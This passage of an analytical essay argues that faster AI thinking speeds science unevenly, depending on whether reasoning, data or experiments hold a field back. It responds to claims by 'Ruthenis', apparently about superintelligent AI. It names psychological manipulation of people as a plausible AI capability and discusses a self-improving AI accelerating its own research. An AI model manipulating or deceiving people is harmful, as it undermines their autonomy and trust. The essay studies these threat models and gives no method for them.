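Scientific problems differ in what holds them back, and the advantage of faster thinking varies accordingly:

| What limits progress | Examples | What much faster thinking would change |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Mathematics; weather forecasts from archived data; perhaps fold switchers with traces of both folds in their alignments | Progress could speed up enormously, if there is enough computing power |
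| Data | Drugs in unfamiliar pockets; cells' responses to untried genetic changes | Laboratories would need fewer measurements, but would still set the pace |
| Experiment | What a new enzyme does; the long-term effects of a treatment | Researchers would choose better experiments, but would still have to wait for each result |

The line between data and experiment is blurry. In the second row, researchers know what to measure but need many more measurements, which laboratories can make in parallel if they have the money. In the third row, researchers can't plan the next step until they know the last result, or the process they are studying is slow, as when a drug's effect over ten years takes ten years to observe.

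Suppose a scientist has 1,000 equally likely theories, and each experiment takes a week. If a typical experiment rules out a tenth of the remaining theories, finding the right one takes 66 weeks. If each experiment has two possible results, a perfect planner would rule out half the remaining theories each time and need ten weeks. Thinking a million times faster would not shorten those ten weeks. Designing experiments with 32 equally likely results each would cut the time to two weeks, and the planner could also run many experiments at once if it had the equipment. These gains are large but far less than a millionfold, and they come from choosing well what to measure.

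New engineering is a fairly plausible example of the advances that Ruthenis expects from existing data alone, because known physics already covers nearly all machines and materials. But engineers build prototypes because their calculations leave things out, and an AI that couldn't build any would have trouble finding out what it had missed. Psychological manipulation is also plausible, since people have left an enormous written record of how they persuade and deceive each other.

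New laws of physics are the weakest candidate. Rival theories of quantum gravity agree about nearly everything that physicists have measured, and many of their differences would appear only at energies about 10^15 times those of the largest particle collider. A new theory might still win support by explaining numbers that physicists now have to measure, such as the masses of particles. General relativity won support in a similar way, by explaining a known anomaly in Mercury's orbit. But nobody can know beforehand whether such an explanation exists.

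Premise 4 doesn't have to hold for every science. A self-improving AI could do without new physics if the problems in its own design were mostly in the first row, and AI research fits that row better than biology does. Its experiments are computations, so researchers can finish many of them within hours and speed them up with more chips. But researchers can't reliably deduce how a new training method will perform, so even a much faster mind would have to wait for some training runs.
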